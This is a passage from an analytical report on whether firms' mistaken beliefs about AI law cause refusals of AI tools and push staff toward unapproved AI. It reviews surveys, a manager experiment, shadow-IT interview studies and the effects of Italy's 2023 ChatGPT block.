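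The mix also depended heavily on the setting. In shops, 29 of 40 cases were excuses. Of the 43 cases about health and safety at work, 17 were over-interpretations and 14 were excuses. A dispute over AI in an office has more in common with the workplace cases than with the shop cases, so the overall figures may overstate how often people cite AI rules as an excuse, although 43 cases is a small sample.

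None of this shows what caused the refusals. Dunlop worked from the published case descriptions and the HSE team's notes, so "fear of legal action" means the file contained evidence of fear. A cautious attitude might lead someone to imagine a rule, but someone who sincerely believes in a rule will also look cautious, and poor training could produce both the caution and the belief. Some of the overlap probably arises because the notes that revealed a wrongly assumed rule may also have been the Panel's reason for finding over-interpretation. Dunlop also tested every logical combination of factors and found none that reliably led to a particular verdict.

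The sample was also skewed, because an excuse that everyone believed would never have reached the Panel. Dunlop is somewhat reassured that 80 of the cases came up more than once, which might mean that the Panel had seen many of the common myths. But publicity could also explain the repeats, since people who read about a case may then report a similar one. The associations can support only ideas for further research, which is how she treats them.

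Tom Jones, head of policy at the law firm Thompsons Solicitors, objected to the whole exercise. He pointed out that 133 people were killed at work in Britain and 78,000 were injured in 2013/14, and he wanted the HSE to spend its time on inspections and prosecutions instead of a "sideshow". The figures are serious, even though his firm earns money from injury claims. The HSE had defended the exercise by arguing that the myths themselves get in the way of safety. *The Dangers of Hanging Baskets* quotes Bill Callaghan, who chaired the commission above the HSE in 2005, as arguing that such stories make it harder to focus attention on the risks that kill people. Neither man provided a measurement of where attention went.

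Jones is right that the method is biased. People brought the Panel decisions they thought too strict, so it would not have found employers who ignored a rule. A firm that investigates only its refusals of AI use will likewise miss cases where it ignored a rule, so it should ask the same questions about some of its approvals.

### Questioning an AI refusal

Dunlop's scheme keeps the verdict on a case separate from the signs of its cause. A firm can do the same by writing down the answers to four questions before it classifies a refusal.

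1. **Which provision do you rely on?** "GDPR" is too vague to check. If nobody can name a provision, the rule may not exist, but the person may also be remembering a real duty from a different law, as with German law on recording speech.
2. **Who told you that?** Put the same question to that person, and carry on until you reach someone who has read the law or the official guidance. Compare the versions, because the misreading arose where the meaning changed. Note what each person stood to gain, though an interest in strictness does not prove that someone is wrong.
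3. **Does the provision cover this use?** The answer needs the facts about the tool, the data, the firm's role and the date. If informed lawyers disagree, record the case as uncertain, since caution may then be a rational response to a vague rule.
4. **What other reason might there be?** It helps to ask, "If the law clearly allowed this, would you approve it?" People will answer more honestly if they are allowed to say that they simply decided against it.

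Suppose a recruiter at the consultancy wants to run rejection letters through an AI grammar checker. The HR manager refuses because "AI in recruitment is illegal". She cannot name a provision, but she shows the recruiter the firm's policy, which includes the line "No AI in recruitment." The compliance manager wrote that line after reading a newsletter from the firm's outside lawyers. The lawyers had correctly explained that new AI systems for filtering or evaluating applicants would face high-risk duties from December 2027.

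The rule's meaning changed twice as it was passed on. The compliance manager read "filtering or evaluating applicants" as covering all recruitment and took future duties to be an immediate ban. The HR manager then treated the firm's ban as a legal one.

The AI Act's high-risk duties do not cover the grammar checker, because it corrects letters after the recruiter has made the decision and does not evaluate anyone. The GDPR applies because the letters contain applicants' names, so the firm needs a legal basis and a suitable contract with the supplier.

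When asked about other reasons, the compliance manager says she knew the Act allowed grammar checkers, but she wanted a rule people could remember and would have had to answer for any exception that went wrong. She might be claiming this in hindsight, and what she wrote to colleagues when she drafted the policy could help show whether she is. The HR manager says she did believe the tool was illegal, but also that the licences would have come out of her budget.

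If the compliance manager's emails support her account, she made a policy choice and explained it badly, and only the HR manager misread the law, so a seminar for the lawyers would be a waste of money. The firm should rewrite the line to name filtering, ranking and evaluating applicants, and label it as company policy. If the HR manager still refuses to pay for the licences after that, her mistake about the law was genuine but didn't affect the decision.

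## Estimating the effect on AI adoption

The HR manager's mistake may not have affected her firm's use of AI. To estimate the effect of such mistakes across many firms, researchers have to compare how much AI each firm uses now with how much it would use if it understood the rules correctly. They can't observe the second amount for a mistaken firm, so they need an experiment or something close to one.

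Asking firms what holds them back doesn't show how much misperceived rules affect adoption. Suppose 100 firms believe that the GDPR bans meeting summarisers. All 100 might name data protection as a barrier, but perhaps only 15 would buy a summariser if they learned the correct rule, because the other 85 don't need one or can't afford it. Suppose another 100 firms already use summarisers and think internal meetings fall outside the GDPR. They would report no barrier, but ten might stop using summarisers once they learned that they need a legal basis and must tell the speakers. Correcting both groups' beliefs would change 25 decisions but add only five users overall.

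### An experiment on rules and intentions

*Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2024) came closest to such an experiment. It gave American managers short texts about AI rules and then asked how much AI they planned to adopt. An earlier working paper by the same four researchers, *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019), reports the design and results in detail.

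The researchers recruited managers through an online survey panel in August 2019 and received 2,610 responses. They dropped people who weren't managers, who worked in businesses with fewer than 50 employees, who admitted they weren't paying full attention, or who rushed through the survey. That left 1,245 managers in health care, retail and wholesale, and transport.

Everyone read an opening paragraph about companies that were already benefiting from AI. The control group then read that firms needed to think about strategy, transparency, bias, safety and privacy, with no mention of any law. Each of the other managers read one of these instead:

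- **General regulation:** the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill then before Congress, would make firms disclose how they built their AI systems and report the systems' effects on matters such as safety and fairness to a government agency.
- **A sector regulator:** managers in health care read that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) planned to approve AI products before sale. Those in retail read that the Federal Trade Commission would probably require firms to assess their AI systems and disclose the effects. Those in transport read that the road safety regulator preferred voluntary guidance and wanted to remove barriers to innovation.
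- **Existing law:** firms could already be liable for negligent uses of AI and for hiring or dismissal decisions based on it.
- **Data privacy:** under the California Consumer Privacy Act, due to start in January 2020, firms would have to disclose how they used and stored personal data.

The managers then said in how many business processes they would adopt AI in the following year, from none to "10 or more". The average was 3.4. All four kinds of text lowered it:

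| Text | Change in number of processes | 95% confidence interval | Change relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| General regulation | −0.55 | −1.06 to −0.04 | −16% |
| Sector regulator | −0.39 | −0.87 to +0.10 | −11% |
| Existing law | −0.62 | −1.10 to −0.14 | −18% |
| Data privacy | −0.44 | −0.83 to −0.06 | −13% |

These estimates adjust for differences among the managers and among their firms. The adjustment matters most for the privacy text. Without it, the text's estimated effect was only −0.30 and not statistically distinguishable from zero.

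Lee and colleagues concluded that sector-specific rules deter adoption less than general ones. The table gives only weak support for this, because the two estimates differ by 0.17 of a process and each has a margin of error of about half a process. The figure for sector regulators also averages three different messages. In retail, all four texts reduced planned adoption by 23 to 28%, including the one about the sector's own regulator. In health care, the FDA text reduced it by only about 3%, although approval before sale was the strictest requirement in the experiment. Perhaps health care managers were already used to the FDA. In transport, no text had a significant effect, but that group was the smallest, and its sector text described hardly any regulation.

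The texts also made managers more concerned about the risks of AI. All four led managers to give more importance to safety. The texts on existing law and privacy raised concern about privacy and data security, and the sector texts raised concern about transparency and, less clearly, about bias. None had a significant effect on concern about layoffs. Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, the researchers' own summary, describes this as a trade-off between ethical awareness and adoption, and finds it more pronounced in smaller firms. Lower adoption is not necessarily a loss, since a manager who drops a plan after thinking harder about safety may be making a better decision.

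It is also unclear whether the managers were giving up on AI. The total they would budget for it did not change measurably. Those who read about general regulation moved about three percentage points of the budget into developing an AI strategy, mostly from training staff and buying software. This would be consistent with a firm postponing some projects until it has a plan.

### What the experiment says about misperception

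Nobody asked the managers beforehand what they thought the law required, and none of the texts corrected a particular error. This leaves more than one explanation for the result for existing law. The law had not changed, so a manager who had never thought about liability for AI would have ended up better informed and less willing to adopt it. If many managers were like that, correcting beliefs would reduce the use of AI. But managers who already knew the law could also have adopted less because the reminder worried them. Lee and colleagues suspect that uncertainty about how existing laws apply and a lack of attention to them both played a part.

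Some of the texts may have misled managers about which firms the rules cover. Managers read that the California law would affect all businesses that trade in Californians' personal information, but it covers only those above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of more than $25 million. The Algorithmic Accountability Act was only a bill, and it would have applied to firms with at least $50 million in annual receipts or personal data on more than a million consumers. Yet planned adoption fell mainly among firms with revenue below $10 million, and neither measure would have covered most of them. The researchers may have inadvertently measured what happens when small firms overestimate a rule's scope. This is a guess, since they did not check what the managers believed after reading the texts.

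The experiment is also old. In 2019, three years before ChatGPT, adopting AI usually meant a project in machine learning, image recognition or language processing, whereas today an employee can start with a subscription or a free account. The managers reported intentions, which are easy to change, and their reports about the present may not have been very reliable either. About 77% said their workplace already used machine learning, which seems far too high for 2019 and suggests that many used the term loosely.

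### Bad news of another kind

Managers may plan to use less AI after hearing any unwelcome news about it. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, a Melbourne Institute working paper, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) tested this with news about jobs instead of rules. In November 2025 they showed each of about 2,000 American and British managers one of three two-minute videos. One summarised evidence that AI can displace workers, another summarised evidence that it raises productivity, and the control video gave neutral facts about AI companies.

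The video about job losses lowered managers' intention to adopt AI by 0.40 standard deviations and their willingness to advocate it by 0.44. A standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary. Roughly two in three managers who saw this video scored below the control group's average, compared with half of the control group. They also planned to employ fewer people, by 0.2 standard deviations, so they were not simply protecting jobs from AI. About 70% of the fall in planned adoption was associated with managers seeing fewer benefits and more risks in AI.

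On the same scale, the effects of the four regulation texts were only 0.14 to 0.22 standard deviations. This doesn't show that job losses are twice as off-putting as regulation, because Merritt and colleagues averaged several questions into one score, which reduces random noise and makes an effect look larger on this scale. They also used a neutral control video, while the control group in 2019 read about bias, safety and privacy. The 2019 control text makes it less likely that general gloom explains the whole effect of the regulation texts, but it could still explain part of it. Isolating the effect of rules would require a control group that hears equally unwelcome news about something else.

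Good news had much less effect. The productivity video changed neither adoption plans nor advocacy on average, probably because over 70% of the managers already viewed AI favourably. Telling a firm that the law is looser than it thought is also good news, so it might raise adoption by less than a warning lowers it. The comparison is imperfect because a firm that has misread the law learns something new from a correction. The video did raise advocacy by around 0.2 standard deviations among managers whose teams rarely used AI. A correction might likewise work well, but only on firms that have misread the law.

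### How many firms name the law

Surveys of actual adoption are much larger than these experiments but provide weaker evidence about causes. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, asks firms with ten or more staff whether they use AI, and asks those that have considered it but don't use it why not. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, from the AI Council, an advisory body to the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry, reports Eurostat's 2025 figures. Almost 20% of EU firms used AI. Among those that had considered it but didn't use it, 70% cited a lack of expertise, 54% unclear legal consequences and 53% worries about breaching data protection. Only 18% said AI was not useful to them.

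It sounds as if the law is holding back half of Europe's firms. But the firms that answered this question make up only 11% of the total, and the share that cites the law depends heavily on who is in the denominator:

| Share of EU firms citing unclear legal consequences, 2025 | |
|---|---|
| Of firms that considered AI but do not use it | 54% |
| Of all firms that do not use AI | about 7% |
| Of all firms | about 6% |

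This gives a rough ceiling on the effect. If unclear law were the only obstacle for every firm that named it, clarifying it would raise the share of firms using AI from 20% to about 26%. The true effect must be smaller, because many firms gave several reasons and because unclear law is not the same as a mistaken belief about it. However, the ceiling leaves out firms that never considered AI because they assumed it was illegal. It also leaves out firms that use AI for one task but avoid it for ten others because they misread the law. Eurostat counts these firms as users, whereas the American experiment would have detected their lower use.

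Experienced readers also misread denominators. Markeviciute (2026), in *Why European businesses are not using AI tools*, reports that unclear legal consequences deter 7.5% of medium-sized firms and 8.1% of large ones, which appear to be shares of all firms. She infers that most firms see AI as potentially useful, because only about 2% of either group called it useless. But firms that had never considered AI were not asked the question, so they can't be counted as seeing AI as useful. In Austria, such firms make up 77% of those that don't use AI (Statistik Austria, 2026).

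Statistik Austria also reports that 11% of firms cited legal uncertainty, apparently as a share of those that had considered AI. The figure makes more sense as a share of all firms that don't use AI. About 48% of the Austrian firms that had considered AI would then have cited legal uncertainty, close to the EU's 54%.

Stated barriers can also change in ways that real obstacles don't easily explain. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of Bulgarian firms in this group citing a lack of expertise rose from 62% to 73%, while the share citing unclear law fell from 54% to 50%. Skills are unlikely to have disappeared that fast. The group includes under 5% of Bulgarian firms, so it may have contained different firms in the second year.

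### Deterrent or convenient explanation

This evidence could mean that regulation deters adoption. More than half of the European firms that considered AI but did not adopt it mentioned the law, and they had no obvious reason to lie to a statistics office. In the American experiment, managers were randomly assigned to read about rules, so differences between firms cannot easily explain why those who did planned to use less AI. The effect was also concentrated in small firms, which fits this reading because they have fewer people who can work out what a rule means.

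On the other reading, firms that lack the skills, money or need for AI blame the law because it is a more respectable reason. The share of firms using AI has grown quickly despite the complaints. In the EU it rose from 8% in 2021 to 20% in 2025, as Statistik Austria notes, though Eurostat widened its definition of AI slightly in the last year. In Germany, Destatis' *Enterprises using artificial intelligence (AI) technologies, by employment size class* (2026) puts the share at 37%, and at 73% among large firms. This growth doesn't rule out deterrence, because adoption might have grown even faster under different rules, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the law is a barrier most firms cannot overcome.

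Firms that use AI worry about the law as well. KMU Forschung Austria (2026) surveyed Austrian firms in information and consulting, where the share using AI rose from 19% in 2024 to 44% in 2026. Data protection was named as a problem in using AI by 46%, and unclear legal consequences by 39%. Of the firms that neither used nor planned to use AI, 52% said this was because they saw no relevance to their business and 30% because they had not looked into it. At least in these trades, worry about the law seems to accompany AI use rather than prevent it. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) similarly reports that, in a European Commission poll, high costs and skill shortages were what blocked wider use among small and medium-sized companies.

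DRCF attributed much of the delay in the UK to organisations themselves, and its findings offer some support for both readings. It said compliance staff wanted "clarity, not more rules", but about 29% of the firms it surveyed called technical skills a main hurdle. In its interviews, successful adopters differed from others less in their budgets than in their leaders' decision to make AI the default. One global law firm had given everyone access from the first day and encouraged teams to raise legal questions early.

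The regulators have an interest in the answer, and the survey itself also gives some reason for caution. DRCF reports that 88% of firms used formal standards such as ISO 42001, a management standard for AI. That seems implausibly high for ordinary businesses, so either the sample was unusual or many respondents overstated their use of standards.

Both readings can be true of the same firm. A consultancy with nobody who understands AI will struggle to choose a summariser and to tell whether the GDPR allows it. In a survey it would tick both "expertise" and "unclear law". Hiring one competent person might solve both problems, but a clear answer from a regulator might also be enough if the firm could manage the rest. The ICO's figures on technologies that UK firms had considered and rejected are ambiguous in the same way. More detailed questions about barriers would not remove the ambiguity,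 because firms may not know what they would do if the law were clearer.

### The experiment nobody has run

A direct test would tell some firms what the law actually requires for their planned use of AI and then see what they do. The researchers would recruit firms considering a specific tool, ask each what it thinks the law requires, and compare its reply with the answers of several independent lawyers, excluding cases where the lawyers disagree.

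Within each group of beliefs, a lottery would then decide which firms receive the lawyers' answer, with the provision and a short explanation. The others would get a note of the same length about something else, such as how to compare suppliers, and the legal answer at the end of the study. The two readings predict different results:

| Belief before the answer | If the belief drives the decision | If the law is only an excuse |
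|---|---|---|
| Too strict | More adoption | No change |
| Correct | No change | No change |
| Too loose | Less adoption, or the same with more safeguards | No change |

If adoption also rose among firms whose belief was already correct, reassurance would explain part of the increase. This would suggest that those firms had been unsure rather than mistaken.

Some firms will not believe the answer they are given, so the researchers should ask them about the law again a few weeks later. Suppose 15% of the overcautious firms that receive the answer adopt the tool within six months, compared with 10% of those that don't receive it. Suppose also that only half of the recipients change their minds. If the answer affects adoption only by changing beliefs, and no firm in the comparison group changes its mind, then receiving the answer raises the chance of adoption by about 5 ÷ 0.5 = 10 percentage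 points for the firms that change their minds.

The study would need almost 700 overcautious firms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 15% adoption at the usual significance level. If everyone believed the answer and adoption rose to 20%, about 200 per group would be enough. If one firm in four is overcautious about its tool, finding even those 400 firms would mean screening 1,600.

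The researchers would have to track purchases and logins instead of intentions. They would also have to ask about unapproved tools, because a company that buys a summariser may only be replacing personal accounts its staff already use. Companies that use the same law firm should go into the same group, because a lawyer who sees the answer for one client will probably pass it on to another that was not supposed to have it.

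Firms that underestimate how strict the rules are raise an ethical problem. A researcher who knows that a firm is about to record people unlawfully can hardly wait six months to warn it. Researchers could warn all such firms immediately, which would leave no comparison group for them, or vary the timing of the warning by only a week or two.

Regulators are well placed to run the experiment because they already advise firms. The DRCF has followed a pilot advice service for AI and digital firms with a new one, the Thematic Innovation Hub. If more firms apply to such a service than it can help, it could allocate places by lottery and follow up the firms that missed out. Applicants are probably keener on AI and less sure of the law than other firms, so the result would apply mainly to firms that would ask for help.

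## Testing whether restrictions lead staff to unapproved tools

A mistaken ban on AI also matters for safety if it pushes staff towards unapproved tools. Many surveys estimate how many people use unapproved AI, but few can show whether a ban was the reason. Older research on shadow IT provides more evidence about people's motives.

### Why people worked around security rules

For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. Their decisions depended mainly on the personal burden of complying, such as the time and effort it took, and the personal benefit. Employees tolerated this burden up to a point, then complied less. Beautement and colleagues call this limited willingness a compliance budget.

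If employees have limited patience for security rules, a needless ban on one tool can make them less willing to follow other rules. Someone who has spent the morning resetting passwords and has just lost access to the summariser may not bother to encrypt client files. Seventeen interviews can show that people reason this way, but not how much patience they have or how quickly a ban uses it up.

Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, analysed a larger set of interviews with 118 employees of one multinational in the United States and Britain. The company invited employees through its newsletter, and its head of information security promised them anonymity. Each interview lasted about 50 minutes, and participants received the equivalent of $40. The interviewers asked what people knew about the security policies and how they got on with them, but didn't ask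 them to admit to breaking them.

Of the 118 employees, 47 described situations in which following the rules slowed their work, 53 said a security measure had stopped them from doing a task, and 43 had resorted to unofficial practices when this happened. One had learned to ask senders to change a file's extension so that it would get past the company's filter. Carelessness doesn't explain these practices, because all 118 understood that they handled important information and 108 said they took active steps to protect it.

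Slow approval mattered too. Thirty-eight people said IT support sometimes took so long that they had to find their own solution, and 13 mentioned borrowing a colleague's login. One described a new team member who received his own access about four months after joining, when he was about to leave.

Kirlappos and colleagues use the term "shadow security" for the precautions that employees often improvised when using these workarounds. One employee copied files to an unencrypted memory stick because it was quicker, then deleted them afterwards, but someone who finds the stick may still be able to recover them. Similarly, an employee using AI might remove a client's name from a transcript before pasting it into a chatbot, but leave in enough detail for anyone in the industry to guess who the client is.

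Managers often went along with this because they also cared more about getting the work done. The three managers in the study had received no security training, although their teams relied on them for advice.

These findings make displacement plausible but may overstate it for AI. Someone without a summariser can still write the minutes, only more slowly, but someone who can't open a client's file can't do the job. The interviewees were also volunteers, so people with a grievance about security may be overrepresented. *Comply or die is dead*, an analysis of interviews with 126 employees, also found a conflict between security and productive work, but it seems to draw on many of the same interviews.

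### What the AI surveys count

Most figures on unapproved AI come from companies that sell technology to employers. BlackFog (2026) sells software to stop data leaks, and 1Password, which published *The Access-Trust Gap* (2025), sells tools for controlling who can log in to what. The software company PagerDuty (*66% of Office Professionals Have Used AI Tools or Services at Work*, 2026), the IT supplier TrustedTech (*Bosses Using Banned AI Are the Biggest Threat to Workplace Data Security*) and the computer maker Lenovo also commissioned surveys. HRD's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* reports a survey from the careers site Resume Now. A high figure is good publicity for most of these companies, which is a reason to look closely at what each one counted.

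| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resume Now, May 2026 | 1,020 employees | AI tools that people had found for themselves | 76% |
| PagerDuty, April 2026 | 1,250 office workers outside IT, at companies with revenue of at least $500 million | Using AI at work while believing that company policy did not allow it | 66% of those who had ever used AI for work |
| BlackFog, November 2025 | 2,000 British and American employees of organisations with over 500 staff | AI tools the employer had not sanctioned | 49% |
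| TrustedTech | 2,001 British and American employees | Unapproved AI tools | 65% of decision-makers, 31% of other staff |
| 1Password, 2025 | 5,200 knowledge workers, including IT staff | AI applications the company had not bought or approved | 27% |
| Lenovo, December 2025 to January 2026 | 6,000 full-time employees of organisations with at least 1,000 staff | AI use outside the IT department's control | Between a fifth and a third |

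The Lenovo result comes from Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training*. The TrustedTech rates come from Help Net Security's *Turns out the C-suite loves shadow AI*, and the sample size comes from Lagonsin's *It & telecoms workers most likely to use shadow AI* (2026).

Much of the variation comes from the difference between "not approved" and "forbidden". Suppose one person at the consultancy uses a translation chatbot that management has never thought about, another uses a research tool while waiting for IT to approve it, and a third uses the banned summariser. All three use unapproved tools, but only the third is defying a ban. If an organisation doesn't give formal approval for any AI tool, everyone there who uses AI counts as an unapproved user. In a survey by the legal publisher LexisNexis, 53% of professionals used generative AI without formal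 approval, while 28% said their organisation had no policy on it and 42% weren't sure whether one existed.

PagerDuty came closest to measuring defiance, because it asked about tools that people believed their employer did not allow, though they could have been wrong. The report's title applies the 66% to all office professionals, but the figure covers only those who had ever used AI for work. If 85% of the sample had done so, the figure for the whole sample would be 56%.

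Some of PagerDuty's other results are hard to believe. Nearly half (48%) of the people who admitted to unauthorised use said they had faced formal consequences, such as a warning or disciplinary action. That would mean nearly a third of everyone who had used AI for work had faced such consequences. Yet 87% of the sample thought their company's leaders trusted employees to work out for themselves which AI tools were best. Perhaps some respondents took "not allowed" to mean "not on the official list", or clicked through the survey without reading it carefully.

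Survey results also depend on the mix of people sampled. TrustedTech asked whether respondents would keep using AI tools if their workplace banned them and they faced disciplinary action. Help Net Security reports that nearly a third said they would. TrustedTech puts the figure at 37% for decision-makers and 19% for those below them, so well over half of the sample must have been decision-makers. In a workforce where one person in ten is a decision-maker, the same rates would average about 21%, close to the 22% that SecurityBrief UK reports for the survey's British employees.

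This is the closest any of these surveys comes to measuring a displacement share, but it relies on people's predictions of their own behaviour. Some who answered yes would stop after the first warning, and some who said they would obey might go back to a chatbot within a week. The question also covered "AI tools" in general, so a person who answered yes might have been thinking of a spelling checker.

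BlackFog reports that 63% of employees think it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if the company provides no approved option. Without a comparison figure, this doesn't show that withholding tools causes unapproved use. BlackFog could have asked half of the sample the same question about a company that does provide an approved tool. If 60% of that half had still found unapproved use acceptable, the missing tool would explain very little of the 63%.

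Fortune (2025) reports a study by Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which workers at more than 90% of companies used personal chatbot accounts, although only 40% of companies had official subscriptions. The 90% figure is a share of companies rather than workers, and a company may need only a few such workers to be included. If each employee had a 10% chance of using a personal account, independently of the others, a firm with 50 staff would have a 99.5% chance of having at least one employee who did.

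### A university study that asked about bans

The best source to weigh against these polls is University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025). KPMG sells advice on AI, but university researchers led the study. They surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 (University of Melbourne, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*), including more than 32,000 workers (Melbourne Business School, *Media and Events*).

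The researchers asked about the employer's policy on generative AI and also about conduct that would break such policies, such as uploading company information to public tools. Among employees who used AI, the share reporting such conduct varied with the policy:

| Employer's policy on generative AI, as reported by the employee | Share reporting conduct that contravenes policies |
|---|---|
| Bans it | 67% |
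| Guides its use | 56% |
| No policy | 33% |
| Employee unsure | 38% |

The figures from the University of Melbourne and KPMG don't support their suggestion that outright bans may be ineffective, because they leave out everyone who obeyed a ban by not using AI. Suppose two firms have 100 employees each. At the firm with guidance, 80 people use AI and 56% of them break the rules, which makes 45 people. At the firm with a ban, only 30 use AI and 67% of them break the rules, which makes 20. The firm with the ban has less than half as many rule-breakers, although a higher percentage of its AI users break the rules.

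A ban also makes more kinds of AI use count as a breach. For example, an employee who asks a chatbot for a synonym breaks a total ban but probably not a guidance policy. Some firms may have introduced a ban because their staff were already pasting client data into chatbots, in which case the misconduct caused the ban. Only about 6% of employees reported a ban, and they may work in unusual organisations, such as banks and defence companies.

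Some employees evidently do obey restrictions on AI. Of the 27% who never intentionally used AI at work, 14% said AI tools were not approved or allowed. That is about 4% of all employees, which isn't trivial given how few reported a ban. Far more of the non-users (58%) said AI was not helpful, required or used for their work.

The study also found that nearly one employee in five didn't know whether their organisation had a policy on generative AI, and that 56% had used AI at work without knowing whether they were allowed to. The survey was anonymous, but its authors warn that people may still have underreported bad behaviour.

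A 2025 survey of British family doctors by the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, found lower rates of use. DNV's *The Shadow AI Catch-22* reports that 28% of the doctors used AI in their clinical practice, including 11% who used public tools and another 4% who combined public and enterprise tools. A doctor's practice may have approved a public tool, so the public-tool figures may include approved use.

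### What happened when Italy blocked ChatGPT

A better test of causation compares people's behaviour before and after a ban with that of similar people who faced no ban. Such a comparison became possible on 1 April 2023, when Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, saying that OpenAI had no legal basis under the GDPR for the mass collection of personal data to train its models. The block ended in late April, after OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns.

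Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied over 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared users in Italy with users in Austria and France before and after Italy's block on ChatGPT. In the first two working days of the block, Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile became about 50% less likely to publish a release, meaning a packaged version of their software. The effect then disappeared. They thought the programmers had probably lost time looking for ways around the block.

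That well-known result was based on releases, which only about 2.4% of these users published on a given day. The broader measures of their activity showed no significant change. Users who listed no organisation were unaffected.

Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), in which they used data on over 36,000 GitHub users, added Spain to the comparison and measured output more broadly. They no longer found an overall fall in output, so the claim that the block halved Italian programmers' output is out of date. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the block, and project owners accepted more of their suggested changes. Experienced programmers closed fewer "issues" (reported bugs or tasks).

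*Beyond Code* (2025), another study of software developers, does report an immediate 8.7% fall in productivity in Italy. It also explains how evasion can hide part of an effect. If a quarter of the affected developers had kept their access, a measured fall of 8.7% would mean a fall of about 11.6% among those who lost it.

Both of Kreitmeir and Raschky's papers include evidence of evasion. Users could get around the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which can make them appear to be in another country. On the first working day, Google searches about VPNs in Italy rose by 52 points more than the pattern in other EU countries predicted. The average over the week was 21 points. Google scales these numbers separately for each country and period, so they don't measure the share of Italians who looked for a VPN.

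The researchers also looked at Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from. The number of Italians using its ordinary entry points barely changed, but the number using "bridges", which are harder to block, rose by about 9%. In their 2024 paper, the researchers call the evidence of evasion "tentative", and they had no daily data on actual VPN use.

This is good evidence that some people react to a sudden block by looking for a way around it. It isn't enough to calculate a displacement share, because nobody knows how many of the searchers had used ChatGPT for work (some were presumably students) or how many got around the block. Many people could also have switched to another chatbot or coding assistant that Italy hadn't blocked, and a count of VPN searches would miss them.

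An employer's ban differs from Italy's block in ways that could strengthen or weaken the effect. Someone who evaded the block reached the same ChatGPT, whereas someone who evades an employer's ban may move from a tool with a proper contract to one without. An employer can also dismiss staff who break the ban. But Italians had to find and install software to get around the block, while an employee with a phone can open a chatbot in seconds. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many organisations forbid VPNs and Tor on their own networks, so the evasion probably happened mainly on private devices and home connections. If some of it was for work, the block may have moved that work off company equipment.

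### Other reasons for using unapproved tools

No published study appears to have tracked staff before and after an employer banned AI or introduced an approved tool, with a comparison group. The existing evidence is testimony. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), a study of blind and low-vision software professionals, included eight people whose companies disallowed generative AI. Some admitted using it secretly, and three participants described using it on a personal laptop instead of a company device. One person who sometimes supervised others had "turned a blind eye" to such use.

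The ban clearly affected how these people used AI, since they moved to a private device to get around it. But they also had more to lose than most by complying. One described having to choose between using AI secretly and being slower than colleagues. If displacement depends on how much someone benefits from the tool, as the compliance budget suggests, it should be higher in this group than among people who find AI only mildly useful.

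In most offices, other explanations, such as habit, are at least as plausible. When Microsoft, which sells AI assistants to employers, asked British employees why they used consumer AI tools at work, 41% said they were used to them in their personal lives, and 28% said their company did not provide an approved option. PagerDuty found that 89% of those who used AI for work had brought at least one tool to their job after first using it privately. Lifting a ban would not change much for these people unless the approved tool were as good as the one they have at home.

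Overcaution could have affected only the 28% whose companies provide no tools, but a company may also provide none because of the price or because nobody has got round to it. If a quarter of that 28% worked for companies that had misread the law, the misreading would account for 7% of the people using consumer tools.

When 1Password asked 1,709 employees why they had downloaded applications of any kind without checking with IT, the most common reason was convenience, at 45%. Another 21% said the approved software did not meet their needs, and only 4% said they hadn't known they should ask. None of the published answers mentioned a ban, so the survey cannot show how much bans mattered. PagerDuty found that 44% of its respondents had used AI to get round the limitations of approved tools, which suggests that supplying a poor tool may not be enough to keep staff from using unapproved ones.

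Many employers have no AI policy for staff to break. In Resume Now's survey, 41% of workers said their employer had given them no tools, training or guidance on AI. A clear policy might help these workers more than a correct reading of the GDPR. The effect of slow approval is harder to assess because AI surveys rarely cover it, and the best figures are from a single company, collected by Kirlappos and colleagues before generative AI existed. Some people may also want privacy from their employer. Help Net Security reports that decision-makers were more likely than other staff to think their organisation monitored AI use, and suggests that some avoid approved tools for that reason.

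1Password's results suggest, but do not prove, that unapproved use persists even where employers encourage AI. In its survey, 73% of respondents said their employer encouraged them to use AI for some of their work, and 27% had used unapproved AI applications. That 27% could in principle be the same people as the 27% whose employers did not encourage AI. This is very unlikely, but 1Password would have to publish the rate of unapproved use for each group to rule it out. Even a high rate among encouraged employees would have more than one possible explanation, because an employer can encourage AI in general and still ban a tool that a particular team wants.

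People also respond to unsatisfactory tools by going without AI. The software company WalkMe surveyed 3,750 executives and employees and found that 54% of workers had bypassed their company's AI tools in the past 30 days and done the work by hand (Fortune, 2026). Fortune attributes this to fear of what AI will do to people's jobs, though some tasks are quicker by hand. Some staff who lose an approved tool may therefore work without AI instead of finding another tool.

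### A survey that would trace the cause

None of these studies recorded whether an employer's restriction came from a misreading of the law. Employees usually can't tell, and the manager who wrote the ban may know the reason but not what staff do on their phones. A survey would have to question both managers and employees at the same employer to connect the reason for a ban with what staff do.

The researchers would first ask the decision-maker which tools the employer forbids or has declined to supply, since when, and why. Independent lawyers would check any legal reason given.

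Staff would answer questions about a specific task, such as "How did you write up your last meeting?" Possible answers would include writing it up by hand, using an approved tool, using a personal AI account and not writing it up at all. Company network logs could help check some answers but would miss a lot, since half of PagerDuty's respondents had used a personal device for AI work.

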